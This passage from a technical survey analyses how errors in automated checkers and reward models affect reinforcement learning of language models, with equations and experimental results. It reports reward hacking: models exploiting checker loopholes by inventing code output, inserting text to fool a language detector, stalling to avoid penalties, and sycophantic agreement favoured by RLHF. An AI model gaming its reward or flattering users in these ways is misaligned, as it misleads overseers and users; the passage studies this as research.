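where $q$ is the share of responses that pass.

The sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, the bad mass $p$ falls toward zero. If $J$ is negative, $p$ rises toward one. If $J$ is zero, $p$ has no tendency to move, although it drifts by chance when groups are finite. If the policy never produces a correct solution, $p$ starts at 1 and stays there, however good the checker is.

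In Rad and colleagues' equation, training with any positive $J$ reaches the same endpoint as training with a perfect checker. They estimate that $J = 0.5$ requires roughly twice as many steps. The comparison of two actions gave a larger factor, $1/J^2 = 4$, because it included sampling noise, which their equation leaves out. When each step follows the gradient exactly, halving the gradient only doubles the number of steps.

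Even in the equation, the slowdown depends on the type of error. Without false fails, nearly all marks become passes as wrong solutions disappear, so the standard deviation of the marks shrinks. Dividing by it enlarges the remaining advantages, and the bad mass eventually falls as $4/(\eta^2 J t^2)$. With false fails, correct responses keep failing at random, so the standard deviation stays above zero and the bad mass falls only as $\sigma_0/(\eta J t)$, where $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}$.

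According to the equation, reducing the bad mass from 50% to 1% takes about 1.5 times as long with a checker that has 50% false passes and no false fails as it does with a perfect checker. With 50% false fails and no false passes, it takes about 5.5 times as long as with a perfect checker, although both imperfect checkers have $J = 0.5$.

### The coding experiment

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs, and flipped unit-test verdicts at random during training. They used 10,239 training problems and eight responses per prompt. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems without flipping the verdicts.

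| $J$ | False passes | False fails | Accuracy after training | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change agrees with the sign of $J$, but the speed does not always follow the equation, since a $J$ of only −0.1 almost destroyed the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew longer as the model got worse. The training software gave zero reward to any response it cut off, which would have added false fails and lowered $J$ further.

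In the two runs with $J = 0.3$, false passes did more damage than false fails. Rad and colleagues cite their late-convergence result in support, but that result predicts the opposite order, with slower convergence under false fails. It also applies only when wrong answers have almost disappeared, and more than 80% of answers were still wrong when these runs ended.

The equation does give the observed order at the start of training. At the initial accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts that learning is 52% as fast with false fails as with correct marks, and 23% as fast with false passes. The measured gains were 40% and 23% of the gain with correct marks. The predicted speeds differ because of the division by the standard deviation. A checker with only false fails passes few responses, all of them correct, and normalization gives each one a large advantage. A checker with 70% false passes approves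 most responses, so a correct one gets only a small advantage. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats all problems as equally hard and also predicts 52% for the run with $J = 0.7$, which achieved 73%.

### Does the result stay the same?

The experiment supports the prediction about direction much better than the prediction about endpoints. All the noisy runs finished with lower accuracy than the run with correct marks, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would have done. A developer with a fixed budget still ends up with a worse model if it learns more slowly.

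The same theory also limits the claim. Many training runs add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference model. The bad mass then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on $J$. If the penalty is strong, the improvement over the reference is proportional to $J/\sigma$. A noisier checker therefore leads to a worse final policy, and more training will not close the gap.

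The size of the loss varies greatly in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe work by El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and no clipping. Random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, and a short test suggested that restoring clipping would recover about 6 of those points. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

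Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random noise delayed training on arithmetic problems but had little effect on final accuracy, which is closer to the predicted pattern. Those problems were easy to learn, and the runs were long enough for the models trained with noise to catch up.

Whether errors strike responses one at a time or whole groups together also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems and compared the two. If one flip reverses the marks of a whole group, it exactly reverses the advantages. When this happens with probability $f$, the expected advantages are

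$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A'] = (1-f)\hat A + f(-\hat A) = (1-2f)\,\hat A.$$

If every response in a group deserves the same mark, flipping all the marks together leaves them identical, so the group still gives the policy no training signal. If errors are independent, equally good responses can receive different marks. With eight correct responses and a 10% chance of a flip for each, at least one is wrongly failed 57% of the time. If exactly one is failed, its advantage is −2.65, although it was as good as the other seven.

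The results are consistent with this account. With correct marks, Qwen3 8B finished with an average score of 0.884 on the validation problems. Flipping 10% of whole groups gave 0.883, while flipping 10% of individual responses gave 0.863. For GLM4 9B, these scores were 0.884, 0.895 and 0.835. With 30% of whole groups flipped, Qwen3 8B lost about 2 points, and at 40% its score dropped substantially. However, Plesner and colleagues had only one or two runs for flips of individual responses, and their validation set contained only 90 problems. With 20% of whole groups flipped, the average loss was under a point, but the confidence interval included a loss of 2.9 points.

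They also drew new noise each time a problem came up. A real checker that wrongly rejects an answer will probably reject it again, in which case repeating the problem does not average out the error.

### What a model of whole responses leaves out

None of this work measures how random errors affect the first action separately from later ones. Rad and colleagues' equation treats a whole response as one choice. In the invented task, the bad mass, or share of failures, could fall by the same amount whether the learner takes the careful path more often or carries out the shortcut better. The first choice changes only if the learner takes the careful path more often.

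The paper's analysis of several correct solutions is the most relevant to this question. If $J$ is positive, GRPO gradually replaces the other correct types of solution with the one that was most common at the start. So if two openings both lead to correct answers, the rarer one may disappear even when the rewards contain no errors. Random errors slow this process but don't change which type is predicted to remain.

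The binary calculation applies more directly to a single step. If false marks depend only on whether the response is correct, and the learner subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected gradient at every token, including the first, is $J$ times its correct value. The first token therefore changes in the right direction on average, and how soon the change becomes visible depends on how much that token influences the outcome.

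### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a learner can correct for them. The 2018 paper on perturbed rewards inverted a confusion matrix to obtain unbiased rewards for control tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* adapts this idea to language models and adds a second method.

Backward correction replaces each mark with

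$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

If 10% of wrong responses pass and 20% of correct responses fail, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.29 and the reward for a fail to −0.14. The corrected rewards then average 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The method needs both error rates and divides by one minus their sum, so the corrected rewards become very large in magnitude when that sum is close to one.

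Forward correction needs only the rate of false fails. It multiplies the gradient of each response by $\rho^-$ after a pass and by $\rho^- - 1$ after a fail. With the same error rates, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average zero over correct responses and −0.7 over wrong ones, so the update pushes the policy away from wrong responses, while correct ones contribute nothing on average. The expected update points in the same direction as the update from correct marks and is $J$ times as large.

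Neither correction adds information. In the example with success rates of 50% and 60%, backward correction restores the gap to 0.10 but enlarges the spread of the marks by the same factor, so the learner still needs 2.8 times as many episodes. Egashira and colleagues say the correction effectively changes the learning rate, which is accurate as long as the errors are random.

The method estimates the rate of false fails during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language-model verifier. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 of a sample of 60 rejections. Scaling up to all 600 gives 100 wrongly rejected answers out of an estimated 500 correct ones, a rate of 20%. A moving average smooths the estimate as the policy changes. The calculation assumes that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection and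 that the rules never accept a wrong answer.

Standard GRPO also undoes both corrections, because they shift and scale a binary reward and group normalization reverses that. The implementation therefore applies them after the point where GRPO would normalize, and uses a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation.

The following table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with the errors that real checkers make.

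| Model | Before training | Rule-based marks | Rules plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected rule-based marks. For three of the four models, simply changing the mark whenever an appeal succeeded did worse than keeping the rule-based marks.

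The gains were much larger in a test with artificial errors whose rate depended on the answer's format. Correct answers were marked wrong 45% of the time in risky formats and 5% of the time in safe ones, while wrong answers were marked correct 20% of the time. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the uncorrected marks reduced its average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, although $J$ was positive for both kinds of format. Backward correction raised accuracy to 31.2%, and forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

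Rescaling alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points. The corrected runs also dropped the normalization within each group, which may account for part of the improvement. An uncorrected run without group normalization would separate the two effects. Gupta and Joshi also report that forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes.

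### Scores that rise under random rewards

If a checker ignores the answer and tosses a coin, $J$ is zero and the reward contains no information about any action. Rad and colleagues' run with such a checker gained only 0.6 points. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger gain in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability one half. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1.

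Changing the chance of a reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70% gave similar improvements at different speeds. When no response received a reward, nothing changed, which follows from the mathematics. The effect largely disappeared on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. On that exam, the flawed rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. They also seldom helped Llama or OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made those models worse.

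Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote its reasoning as Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training on flawed rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Random rewards thus strengthened a useful approach even though they did not favour answers that used it.

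This shift accounts for only part of the gain. If accuracy on each kind of answer stayed the same, raising the share of code answers from 65% to 90% would add 8 points, and raising it to 100% would add 11.5. The rest must come from higher accuracy on one or both kinds.

Shao and colleagues first left the mechanism open, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute it to clipping. Suppose the clipping limit is a 20% change in a token's probability in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never stops random rewards from raising its probability, but it does stop random penalties from lowering it further once it falls to 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, at 0.12 and 0.08. Random rewards can therefore favour tokens that were already likely. The zero-mean derivation doesn't cover this case, because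 clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. The effect requires several updates per batch, since clipping has no effect on the first update.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) disputes this explanation. Chen and colleagues find that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy more deterministic, and that this alone does not improve accuracy. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the objection is that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal. Gupta and Joshi also note that gains appear outside the Qwen family.

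Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced little or no improvement, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse. Youden's index predicts this pattern.

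*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of the model that Shao and colleagues had trained and found signs that training had activated memorized answers. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but Llama and OLMo did not. Memorization may not be the whole explanation, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* used training questions from sources not listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though the test questions could still be contaminated.

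A weak starting score could also inflate the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even irrelevant text could sometimes produce a high score before training.

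*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the most recent account, emphasizes what the model can already do. The researchers trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on sequences of random tokens, presented either alone or inside an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The outcomes differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers argue that an instruction can prompt useful behaviour even without a real problem to solve, and that some random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

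A change in the opening of a model's answers is weak evidence that the model learned that opening from the final reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a run with random rewards, testing more than one model family, and using problems written after the model's training data ends. If the opening changes just as much in the random-reward run, the reward's information about the outcome did not cause the change.

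## Errors that favour one path over another

As long as correct work passes more often than wrong work, random errors shrink the difference in average reward between two early actions but can't reverse it. To reverse it, the errors must favour the worse action.

### The condition for an undistorted choice

Let $\bar e(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\tilde R - R \mid s,a]$ be the expected reward error when the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy to the end. Without discounting, the expected delivered reward after the action is $Q(s,a) + \bar e(s,a)$. The value of the state averages this sum over the policy's actions, so it contains the average error too. Subtracting the value gives the advantage according to the marks:

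$$\tilde A(s,a) = A(s,a) + \bar e(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,\bar e(s,a').$$

Errors in the final reward distort an action's estimated advantage by the expected error after that action, minus the expected error averaged over the policy's actions at that point. If the expected error is the same after every action, the two terms cancel, and even a large error leaves the learner's preferences unchanged. With two actions, the worse one looks better only if its expected error exceeds the other's by more than the difference in their true expected rewards.

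Two paths can have different expected errors even when their error rates are equal. If a checker passes 20% of failures on both paths, the path with more failures gets more false passes.

The same condition appears in the policy gradient. The corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* assume random errors. When the errors depend on the response as well, a term remains: the covariance between the error and the direction in which the response moves the parameters. For a choice between two paths, where $p$ is the probability of the careful one, errors in the marks add

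$$p(1-p)\,\big[\bar e(\text{careful}) - \bar e(\text{shortcut})\big]$$

to the expected gradient of the log-odds.

### An informative checker and a wrong first choice

Suppose the careful path in the invented task now succeeds 70% of the time and the shortcut 40%. The checker passes every successful attempt, but it also passes 5% of failed attempts on the careful path and 60% of failed attempts on the shortcut. The learner is equally likely to take either path at the start.

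| | Careful path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Expected error | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
| Average mark | 0.715 | 0.76 |
| True advantage | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Advantage according to the marks | −0.0225 | +0.0225 |

The shortcut is worse by 0.30 but gains 0.345 more from errors, so the learner comes to prefer it.

Most of the checker's verdicts are right. When both paths are used equally often, it passes every success and 41.7% of failures, so Youden's index is about 0.58. If it passed the same share of failures at random, regardless of path, the index would be the same, and the average reward would be 0.825 for the careful path and 0.65 for the shortcut.

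The index is also positive on each path, at 0.95 and 0.40. As the learner moves to the shortcut, the overall index falls toward 0.40 but never below it. The average mark rises from 0.74 to 0.76, while the true success rate drops from 55% to 40%. Rad and colleagues' equation, which predicts fewer failures whenever the index is positive, doesn't cover this case. It lets error rates change over time but gives all wrong responses the same false-pass rate at any moment.

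More training makes the learner more likely to favour the wrong path. The incorrect rewards differ only slightly between the two paths, so after a short run the learner could favour either one by chance. It would need about 1,500 episodes of each path to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With correct rewards, about 40 would be enough to detect the true difference.

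Practice at the later steps could correct the learner's preference for the shortcut, because fewer failures leave fewer chances for false passes. If careful work came to succeed 95% of the time and the shortcut 60%, their average marks would be 0.95 and 0.84. But a learner that has already settled on the shortcut rarely tries the careful path, so it has little chance to learn this.

Correcting for the average error rate doesn't fix the ranking either. Backward correction with a false-pass rate of 41.7% gives averages of 0.51 for the careful path and 0.59 for the shortcut, so the shortcut still scores higher. Using a separate error rate for each path recovers the true averages of 0.70 and 0.40 exactly. To do this, the designer would have to know in advance which early choice the errors depend on, and would need some trusted marks for episodes on both paths.

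False fails can also reverse the choice. If the checker rejected 45% of successful careful work and made no other errors, the careful path would average 0.385, slightly below the shortcut's 0.40.

### Constant offsets and unfinished episodes

A constant offset in the end-of-episode reward has the same expected value after every action, so it doesn't change the expected gradient, even without a baseline. A baseline subtracts the offset, and without one the individual gradient estimates are noisier.

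This holds only if every episode ends and receives the same offset. Suppose the checker lowers every mark by 1, so that a pass earns 0 and a fail earns −1, but an episode that never finishes still earns 0. The careful path now averages −0.30 and the shortcut −0.60, while stalling until time runs out earns 0. Stalling would rank last under correct marks, but it now ranks first because it avoids the offset.

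Discounting can have a similar effect when the paths differ in length. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the careful path takes 20 steps and the shortcut takes five. Correct marks give discounted returns of 0.58 and 0.38. If the checker adds 2 to every mark, the returns become 2.23 and 2.31, which favours the shortcut because its extra 2 is discounted over fewer steps. The total error from a mistake repeated at every step would depend on length even without discounting, since a longer episode has more steps.

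Length limits can also cause unequal errors. Rad and colleagues' experiment gave zero reward to responses that were cut off. If careful answers run longer and hit the limit more often, this rule penalizes the decision to be careful, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

### Reward changes that preserve the best policy

Some designers deliberately add rewards for intermediate progress. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

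$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. Over an episode, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The learner can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode has already started there. If every terminal state has zero potential, the change in reward at the last step cancels whatever the learner gained by moving to states with higher potential. The total change is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

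A nonzero terminal potential leaves some of that gain in place. Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 0.1 at the end of the careful path and 0.5 at the end of the shortcut, perhaps because the shortcut's output looks more finished. Apart from the shared starting term, the average returns become 0.80 and 0.90, which favours the shortcut. Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential would avoid this, but it acts as a constant offset and causes the same problem when discounted paths differ in length.

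If the software stops an episode at a time limit and leaves the last potential in the total reward, the learner can increase that total by waiting in a high-potential state until time runs out.

The sum also shows that an error in the final mark is harmless if it depends only on the starting state. A checker that adds 0.2 to every mark on easy questions and nothing on hard ones doesn't change which opening is best for either kind of question. The error becomes harmful if the extra 0.2 depends on how the learner answers.

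### When a weaker reward changes the choice

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how the paths rank, provided that the learner optimizes only that reward. If an action also carries a penalty that doesn't shrink with the reward, reducing the reward can leave it too small to outweigh the penalty.

Suppose an early action carries a penalty of 0.5 and leads to a final reward of 1 with probability 0.8, while skipping it brings no penalty or reward. The action is worth $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$. If a fault cuts the final reward by 40%, the action is worth $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = -0.02$, and the learner does better to skip it. Skipping becomes the better choice once the cut exceeds 37.5%. The expected error is −0.32 after acting and zero after skipping, so the error favours skipping even though the fault cuts every final reward by the same percentage.

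Random false marks weaken a reward in the same way. In this example, the action remains worthwhile only if Youden's index exceeds 0.625. When actions carry penalties, noise that would otherwise only slow learning can therefore change which first action is best. An agent may face such a choice when deciding whether to run an extra check before submitting its work, if its designer penalises time or tool use.

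Language models often train with another fixed cost, the KL penalty. If the objective is the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and the reference policy picks each path half the time, the optimal policy's log-odds for the careful path equal the reward gap divided by $\beta$. A gap of 0.30 with $\beta = 0.1$ gives log-odds of 3, or a probability of 95%. Cutting the reward by 40% lowers that to 86%, which still favours the careful path. Standard GRPO's normalization would undo such a uniform cut before the penalty applies, but not the change in the previous example, where the mark shrinks while the cost, which is also part of the reward, stays fixed.

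### Corrupted reward channels

In Everitt and colleagues' theory, errors depend on which state the learner reaches. The theory extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of states, actions, transitions and rewards, by giving each state its own corruption function. This function returns the true reward if the state is scored accurately, but in a fully corrupted state it might return 1 whatever the true reward is.

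The invented task fits this description if each final state records both the path taken and the work produced. The corrupted states are those where a shortcut failed but still passed, and the learner moves toward them because their observed reward is high.

They proved that no learner can cope with arbitrary corruption, so they looked for assumptions that might help. One is that designers have secured some states against error and that at most $q$ of the remaining states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward always stays close to the true one, but none of their examples, including the circling boat, satisfies this.

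"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent that uses Bayesian methods to reason about possible corruption may suffer nearly the greatest possible regret, even when the number of corrupt states is limited. This holds even in an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state, stay there, and find plenty of states with high true reward. For example, a house robot that receives full reward in the shower and somewhat less for baking cakes cannot tell from those rewards alone which is false.

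"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proposes two remedies. One gives the agent information that doesn't pass through the corrupted state, such as evaluations made in a safe state. The other, quantilization, has the agent choose at random among highly rated options instead of always taking the top one. If five of 100 highly rated options are corrupt and one of those five has the highest observed reward, an agent that maximizes reward picks a corrupt option every time, while one that chooses among all 100 with equal probability does so 5% of the time. Quantilization therefore needs good options to far outnumber corrupt ones, and it gives up some reward when the checker is accurate.

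### Training with a loophole in the checker

Egashira and colleagues tested several error patterns on language models learning to add and subtract decimal numbers. They chose arithmetic so they could always compute the correct mark alongside the flawed one. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions, with four answers to each. They tested the models on 500 other questions.

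| Checker during training | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Accurate | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 93.0% | 85.2% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Passes any answer with a certain conversational word | 54.3% | 64.3% |
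| Passes any answer with a certain programming word | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The two word-based loopholes had very different results. With the conversational word, the models opened their answers differently but mostly solved the problems as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer passed, so the marks no longer distinguished good arithmetic from bad and improvement stopped. With the programming word, the models changed their whole approach, writing code they couldn't run and then inventing its output. That early choice ruined the answers, but the checker still rewarded them.

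Qwen may have learned less by the plateau than it seems. Before training, it scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers less randomly, not far below the 64.3% it reached with the conversational loophole.

To explain why some loopholes are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in correct answers. They trained OLMo about 60 times, each time using a different three-word phrase as the loophole. Phrases that were common at the start of training caused a collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm.

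Two of their examples had almost the same conditional advantage, at −0.14 and −0.13, but the phrase appeared in 5.9% of the untrained model's answers in the first and 12.8% in the second. The final true reward was 0.89 with the rarer phrase and 0.02 with the more common one. A plausible reason is that when few answers contain the phrase, most passes come from correct work, so training strengthens what correct answers have in common. As correct answers become more frequent, the loophole's advantage over the average answer also shrinks.

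Their tests with partly reliable loopholes support this. When the programming word earned a false pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word worked only 50% of the time, the models ignored the loophole. It is hard to do better than a guaranteed pass by solving problems honestly, but a model that solves most problems can pass more than 50% of the time without the loophole.

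The overall error rate did not reliably predict the damage. In one test, the checker passed near misses only on one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet accuracy was lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error led the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

False fails mostly delayed learning, but they could completely change the early actions. In an extreme case, the checker failed every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive text that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. Accuracy alone would not have shown the change in how the answers began.

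The main patterns recurred across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, when training started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the model never produced the programming word, so it never received a false pass through that loophole.

Using an accurate checker for one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases, the models kept the opening phrase that the faulty marks had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so some accurate marks can restore performance without removing the phrase.

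### Errors in an ordinary test suite

Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced their errors, whereas Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Its tests accept some wrong programs, the same ones every time. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used a separate suite of about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

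The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 other problems, scored with the larger kind of suite, the models trained on those tests were only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite rose only slightly during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%. Two other small models gave similar results.

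Only some of these false passes were mistakes by the checker. Zhang examined all 2,821 of them and classed 47.6% as genuinely wrong programs. Many of the rest failed because of defects in the larger suite, such as invalid inputs.

GRPO gave the wrong programs little chance to overtake the correct ones. When both appeared in the same group and passed, they received the same advantage. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, however, the larger suite rejected every passing program, so only false passes received a positive advantage. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones.

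The small difference between the conditions is only limited reassurance, because training improved accuracy by just 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP problems. A loss of 0.74 points would be a substantial part of that gain. Training also lasted only 400 steps, which left little time for a harmful habit to develop.

The two studies differ in how widely an error applied. In Egashira and colleagues' study, the word earned a pass on every question, so each episode could reinforce the same opening. In Zhang's, false passes went to particular programs for particular problems, and all 55 genuinely wrong programs in the largest cluster were different. If all openings lead to similar numbers of false passes across problems, the expected error is similar after each opening and the condition predicts little distortion. Zhang didn't compare openings, so the experiment didn't test that prediction.

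## How a reward model's mistakes reach the start of a response

Many qualities people want in a language model's responses, such as tact or clarity, have no answer key for a verifier to check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead scores responses with a reward model trained on people's choices between responses. The reward model's mistakes are often systematic. If raters overrate one kind of response, the reward model learns to overrate it too, and the first few tokens of a response may determine whether it is that kind.

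### From a rater's choice to a score

Suppose a user asks, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" The model can begin with "Yes" and go on to agree, or begin with "No" and correct the mistake.

RLHF starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. A rater chooses the better response in each pair, but the choice applies to the whole response and doesn't show which words decided it. The choice can also be wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that raters might choose an agreeing reply over a true one because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's misconception.

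The next step trains the reward model $r$ on these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the other one. With enough data, the difference between two scores approaches the log-odds of the raters' choice. If raters choose the agreeing "Yes" reply over the "No" reply 55% of the time, "Yes" scores 0.2 higher. Raters who looked up the answer might choose "Yes" only 31% of the time, which would make its score 0.8 lower than that of "No". The reward model has overrated "Yes" by 1.0, even though it fits its training ratings perfectly.

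Agreeing replies can win most comparisons without getting higher scores on average, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided choices. If nine agreeing replies each beat the correction 60% of the time, and an absurd tenth one beats it 2% of the time, agreeing replies win 54% of the comparisons, but their average score is slightly below the correction's. Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign of the average log-odds determines which kind of reply the reward model gives higher scores on average, if the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' preferences.

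The policy then writes new responses, and the reward model gives each finished response one score. That score becomes part of the reward for the last token, so an error in it arrives there first. Every token also carries the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbf{1}[t = T]\; r(x,y).$$

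Finally, the training algorithm, traditionally PPO, turns these rewards into advantages and updates the policy. How much of the error reaches the earlier tokens depends on this step.

### The first token of a 500-token response

Zhang puts the typical response length in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, GAE passes a share $\lambda^k$ of the score directly to a token $k$ steps before the end.

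| Token | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | effectively 0 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 250th | 0.0003% | 8% | 100% |
| 400th | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 450th | 8% | 61% | 100% |
| 490th | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 500th | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) used $\lambda = 0.95$ for PPO. At that setting, only the last 90 tokens each receive more than 1% of the score. If the reward model overrates the "Yes" reply by 1.0, the error adds about eight trillionths to the first token's advantage.

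The update to the first token therefore depends on the critic. Suppose the policy begins with "Yes" half the time, and the "Yes" and "No" replies score 1.2 and 1.0. A critic that predicts the same value after either word provides no signal for changing the policy's first word. Once the critic has learned the scores, it predicts 1.1 before the first token and 1.2 after "Yes", so the first prediction error is $+0.1$. If "Yes" replies received their correct score of 0.2, the error would be $-0.4$, so the scoring mistake makes "Yes" more likely when the update should make it less likely.

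The critic may not detect the difference immediately. If it detected the agreement only at the 50th token, about 8% of the change in its value estimate would reach the first token, because GAE gives less weight to later changes. *TPPO* (2026) proposes a way to make critics track changes in value more accurately.

With $\lambda = 1$, the first token's advantage is the whole score minus the value predicted at the start. For a "Yes" reply, this is again $1.2 - 1.1 = +0.1$, but the error affects the first token's advantage from the first update, even if the critic doesn't yet predict different values for different openings.

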